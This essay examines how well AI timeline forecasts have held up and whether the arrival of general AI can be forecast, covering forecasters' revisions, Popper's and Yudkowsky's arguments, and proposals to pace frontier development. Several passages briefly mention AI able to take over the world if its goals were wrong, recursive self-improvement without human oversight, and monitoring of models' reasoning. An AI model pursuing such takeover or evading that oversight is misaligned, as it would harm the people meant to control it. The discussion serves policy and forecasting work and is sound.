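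The grade for Altman's forecast depends heavily on its wording, because he presented it only as a possibility. Coding agents did sell well. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it rated the prediction that agents would begin to transform programming in 2025 as fairly accurate. It cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025. Amodei's forecast was more precise and clearly failed, though AI now does much of the coding at leading AI companies. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months.

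AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment either. Todd and most of the forecasters he scored expected no large effect by now, though the result counts against anyone who promised a rapid transformation of the economy. Sales of $100 billion a year are enormous for two young companies but only about a thousandth of world output, so revenue can double several times before national statistics show much.

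### Whether the errors share a direction

Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores and company revenue, and they have greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. They have tended to overestimate public concern, and company leaders have expected AI to affect work sooner than it has. The errors differ by subject, so moving every forecast date earlier would not correct them all.

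The benchmark record also exaggerates the tendency to underestimate. Benchmark designers choose problems that current models mostly fail, so scores start low and have little room to fall. In 2021, the score on MATH was 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7% could be at most about six points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Large errors will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if each forecast was sensible. A fairer check is how often the result beats the median forecast, which should happen about half the time. In the 2025 survey, results beat the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, but only barely on two of them.

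A more important bias is that easily scored questions tend to cover quickly checked work, which reinforcement learning improves most. Cotra notes that she chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. We would therefore expect the gap between mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, and wedding planning, which involves many suppliers and months of changing plans. General AI has to do both kinds of work, so forecasters who move their date for it earlier because AI beat the benchmark forecasts may be overcorrecting.

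Collections of famous predictions have the opposite bias, because they favour the boldest claims. The Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely to fail. The annual State of AI Report, which ends with about ten predictions for the next year, has a more complete record. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. This 48% hit rate means little without probabilities, because it would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance and poor if each had an 80% chance.

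### How the medians have moved

Some forecasters have repeatedly revised their dates for general AI. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as collected by the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's earliest figures are reconstructed from probabilities he gave for 2040, and some of his later ones are for similar but not identical milestones. The April 2026 figures are calculated from the shift of about 1.5 years that the AI Futures Project reported that month.

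| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
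| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By November 2026, the group's members gave this milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The Metaculus community's forecasts moved even faster for a time. The median date for "weakly general" AI was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042, then fell to January 2026 within about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Over the same year, the median for its harder question fell from mid-2057 to October 2031. It was still about 2031 at the end of 2024 and had moved to 2033 by February 2026. January 2026 passed without an announcement of weakly general AI, and the Ledger still listed that question as open in September. This is weak evidence against the forecast, since even a well-calibrated median is too early half the time.

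Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also changed direction. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he moved away from very short timelines in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At that point he expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why he later expected it to be faster.

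New evidence should change a forecast, so a large revision doesn't show that the forecaster was careless. But forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move to an earlier date next month, they already have a reason to do so today.

For probabilities, this follows from a simple rule. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving before 2030 and is waiting for the test results of a new model. There is a 25% chance that the results will be impressive and raise the forecast to 70%. The other 75% of the time, the forecast has to fall to 30%, because

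0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

The forecast will probably fall, but the less likely change is three times as large, so the expected change is zero.

Medians don't have to follow this rule. If general AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is always about six and a half years, so every year without general AI moves the median date one year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. We should instead look for drift in the probability of arrival by a fixed date. The chance of arrival within ten years starts at 65.1% and falls to 61.3% for the same date if the first year passes without general AI. The 10% chance that general AI arrives in that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, balances this small fall.

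Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16, so the run is a mild sign that he was reacting too slowly. He had been discounting short timelines because he thought people who work on AI tend to be biased toward them. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier until 2022, later throughout 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so it shows no steady drift.

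But a forecast can also move back and forth too much. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the squares of all later changes in that probability should add up to p(1 − p) on average by the time the question resolves. For a 40% forecast, that is 0.24. A forecast that swings by 20 percentage points every month would reach 0.24 in six months and 0.96 in two years, which suggests that the forecaster is reacting to noise. To make this check possible for timelines, forecasters would have to publish their probability of the same milestone by the same date at every update, instead of only a median.

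## Arguments that the date cannot be forecast, and replies

Better scoring is no use if nobody can forecast the date of general AI. There are several arguments that nobody can, and none relies on a particular model or data set.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no science can foretell the course of history. His targets included Marxists who claimed to know where society was heading. Mises Wire, an online magazine on economics, sets out his argument in three steps:

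1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is the important one. Popper held that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Describing a discovery fully in advance would require having already made it. Anyone who could have written down the design of the transformer, the neural network behind today's language models, in 2010 would have invented it seven years early. If general AI depends on discoveries that nobody has made, then nobody can say when it will come. In a review of the book quoted by its publisher, Routledge, Samuel Brittan wrote that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

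A forecaster can estimate when something will happen without being able to describe how. Nobody in 1975 could have explained how factories would make the chips of 2005, yet computing became cheaper at a fairly regular rate. The price depended on many improvements, and it hardly mattered which ones came in a given year.

The reply works only when there are many discoveries. If useful ones arrive at random and average 100 a year, there will be between 90 and 110 in about two years out of three. If progress depends on one idea of a kind that turns up once a decade on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't arrive in the next decade. Popper's argument is therefore weak if general AI needs thousands of small improvements to known methods, but strong if it needs a single new idea.

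Even if an overall measure such as pretraining loss improves regularly, that may not settle when a particular ability will arrive. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects transformative capabilities at a certain pretraining loss but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The two views are consistent, but someone who wants to know when AI will run a research project also has to know the loss at which it could do so.

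Popper also distinguished trends from laws. A trend depends on conditions and can change when they do, as in the sudden change in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain found. Popper accepted that trends can be useful in practice, but not that they justify unconditional predictions. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself.

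Popper thought most scientific predictions have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". The models based on computing power fit this form because they give a date for general AI if effective compute grows at a stated rate and a stated amount of it is enough. Popper's argument doesn't rule out such forecasts, but it is a good reason to doubt forecasts that leave out the conditions.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

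Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that, historically, the people who achieve a breakthrough have often thought it was decades away until shortly before they succeeded, and that everyone else knows less than they do. He concludes that people will dispute the signs of general AI until it arrives, and that such developments can rarely be forecast with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

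The title refers to a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. By Yudkowsky's account, students on their own responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. He thinks the students with the actors were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects no such signal for general AI.

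Yudkowsky's main examples are the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later, he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that useful power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but he admits he didn't keep the citation.

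The Fermi example is the weaker of the two. Being 90% confident that something is impossible leaves a 10% chance that it will work, so one such surprise doesn't prove bad judgement. Fermi was also estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when it would happen. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi had changed his mind at least three months before the reactor ran, because by then he could see how to build it. Fermi therefore had some warning, although the public had none.

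A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky picked examples in which insiders were wrong. To measure how often they are wrong, someone would have to list technologies without regard to the outcome and record what insiders said about each at different times. Those records would include Simon and Newell, leading AI researchers whose predicted date for a computer chess champion was thirty years too early.

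Suppose experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when success is decades away, and 30% of the time when it is two years away. Hearing them say it should triple the odds that success is decades away rather than two years away. If they say it 90% of the time in both cases, the odds should not change. Yudkowsky's view is close to the second case, because he thinks not knowing how to do something feels much the same fifty years before success as two years before. Two anecdotes can't show whether 30% or 90% is the right figure.

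A commenter on the essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of remaining rolls is 20. If general AI has a constant chance of arriving each year, the median wait likewise never shrinks. But the person rolling can always give correct probabilities of getting a 1: 5% on the next roll, 40% within ten rolls and 64% within twenty. If breakthroughs arrive like this, no alarm will precede them, but forecasters can still be well calibrated.

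Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where prominent AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Within months a new result on the schemas reached about 70%, closer than expected but still below that range. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence didn't come from any model of progress. Forecasters now routinely answer questions like his, as Cotra did with her ten tasks for 2026.

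His prediction that people would keep disagreeing has held up. In late 2026, serious forecasts for various forms of advanced AI still range from 2027 to 2040 and beyond. He also thought people would be embarrassed to say general AI was even ten years away until just before it arrived. Heads of leading companies now openly give dates two or three years away, so either he was wrong about the embarrassment or general AI is as close as they think.

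### An event that happens once

Another argument concerns evidence about the forecasters:

1. Showing that a forecaster is well calibrated takes many forecasts of the same kind, so that we can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.
2. General AI will arrive for the first time only once.
3. Therefore, nobody can show that they are well calibrated about its arrival.

A single outcome does provide some evidence. If one forecaster gives general AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 20%, its arrival by then would favour the first by four to one, though we would learn this too late to use it.

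The usual reply is to score forecasts of milestones along the way. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used past results to test six methods of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some methods predict a score directly from a model's release date or training computation. Others first predict a broader measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's judgements, and then convert it into a benchmark score. Researchers can repeat such tests with every new group of models, so they can identify bad methods without waiting for general AI.

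Success on these milestones may not carry over to general AI, as the *AI 2027* scenario illustrates. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated that at the pace it had measured so far, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Without counting AI's help with research, the group expected it to be even later, because growth in computing power and staff would slow. Yet by November, it judged AI's contribution to research to be ahead of the scenario. Benchmark scores and company valuations had been a poor guide to that contribution, which mattered most.

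Milestones closer to general AI should be more useful for judging forecasts. The AI Futures Model's failure to predict the recent research speedup matters more than a missed benchmark score, because the model uses that speedup to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. A forecaster who had predicted the speedup correctly would deserve more trust in their forecasts for 2027, though one success would still not justify much.

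### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of general AI can affect when the event happens. It reaches the people who build, fund and regulate AI, and they may speed up or slow down in response. An accurate forecast may therefore become false because people believe it.

In the same post that forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues urged companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally with an international agreement to follow. If companies do so, the Superhuman AI Researcher won't arrive by the forecast date. Forecasting an early date can also speed up development by attracting investors or alarming a rival company.

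Accurate forecasts are still possible in principle. Suppose that a forecast of two years would lead governments to slow development so that it took five, while a forecast of six years would make them relax so much that it took three. If the actual time falls steadily between those points, a forecast of four years would come true. But to find that number, the forecaster has to know how governments would react.

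This reaction has already begun. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. The legislation would also require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside companies. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies must slow down enough to get through the next stage safely. He objects to treating AI's risks as "a set of grim cosmic dice", because they depend on people's choices. The date when general AI arrives also depends on people's choices.

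Pachocki has proposed a limit on pretraining loss, and one milestone he suggests for moving past it is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. When developers crossed the limit would then depend on when somebody invented that successor, and Popper's argument implies that the date of such a single discovery is hard to forecast.

In December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he saw problems with using loss as the limit. Lorica (2026) summarises two of these problems in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

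Those unused improvements could make a later takeoff steeper. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but warn that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit ended. Suppose that AI would normally reach some threshold in 24 months, and that companies keep their models at today's level for the first 12. If research stops too, AI reaches the threshold in month 36. If research continues at full speed and companies apply the backlog within three months of the limit ending, AI returns to the old trend by month 15 and still reaches the threshold in month 24, but 15 months of progress happen in three. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better pretraining algorithms.

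These proposals are a reason to make two forecasts, one of what will be technically possible and one of what people will choose to do. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so they forecast only the first. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will be technically possible by the end of 2027, and a 30% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it. If the two are unrelated, the chance of it arriving by then is 60% × 70%, or 42%. But people are more likely to slow down when the danger looks close. If the chance of a slowdown rises to 45% when the technology is within reach, the chance of it arriving falls to 60% × 55%, or 33%.

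Separating the forecasts has a drawback, because if a slowdown happens, nobody can properly score a forecast that assumed none. A slowdown would also change what the data mean. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports measures of AI's role in the company's research and notes that the numbers would probably shift if companies coordinated on pacing. As in the Lucas critique, a trend measured under one policy may not continue under another.

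### Broad timelines

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues for spreading the probability widely and planning for both early and late arrival, as a middle course between naming a year and refusing to forecast. Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and could double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median in March was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to a hundred years away.

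Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of those people also have wide ranges themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI to become as good as top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ended after 2050. Ord thinks that reporting this as "four years" would mislead almost everyone, because people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

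By November, Kokotajlo's group thought that the same kind of AI could well arrive before 2028. Someone who had prepared for the whole range of dates would only have needed to change how much they prepared for each, rather than start again like someone who had planned only for 2030.

But disagreement alone doesn't show how wide a forecaster's range of dates should be. Ord's argument is strongest when the people who disagree have seen the same evidence. Many of the forecasts he relied on came before METR's findings at Anthropic, and a forecaster who trusts those findings can reasonably use a narrower range. The findings cover only one company, though, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind them, so they don't justify ruling out a long wait.

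Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty. A minister might pick whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the minister might wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it is too late to do much. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his July interview, also calls it a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

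Ord also does not think that the possibility of an early date should rule out all slow work. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he saw roughly a one in five chance that transformative AI would come sooner, so the book would keep about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. He acknowledges that AI safety work may also be more valuable now because fewer people are doing it, which favours quicker projects.

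A plan can depend more on the spread of a forecast than on its median. Suppose two projects would each be worth $100 million if they succeeded. An emergency plan costs $5 million and is useful only if general AI arrives within three years. A training programme for researchers costs $20 million and is useful only if general AI takes more than 15 years. The table gives each project's expected gain after costs under three invented forecasts, in which the logarithm of the wait for general AI follows a bell curve.

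| Median wait | 80% interval | Chance within 3 years | Chance after 15 years | Emergency plan | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 to 15 years | Below 0.1% | 9% | –$5 million | –$11 million |
| 10 years | 2 to 47 years | 16% | 37% | +$11 million | +$17 million |
| 15 years | 3 to 70 years | 9% | 50% | +$4 million | +$30 million |

The first two forecasts have the same median, but the two projects are worth funding only under the wide one, not the narrow one. They are still worth funding if the wide forecast's median moves five years later. The median would matter more for a project whose value depended on whether general AI took more or less than ten years.

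The emergency plan is worth funding if the chance that general AI arrives within three years is above 5%, and the training programme is worth funding if the chance of a wait longer than 15 years is above 20%. Someone who gives general AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 should therefore fund the emergency plan. They should fund the training programme too only if more than 20 of their remaining 35 percentage points fall after 2041.
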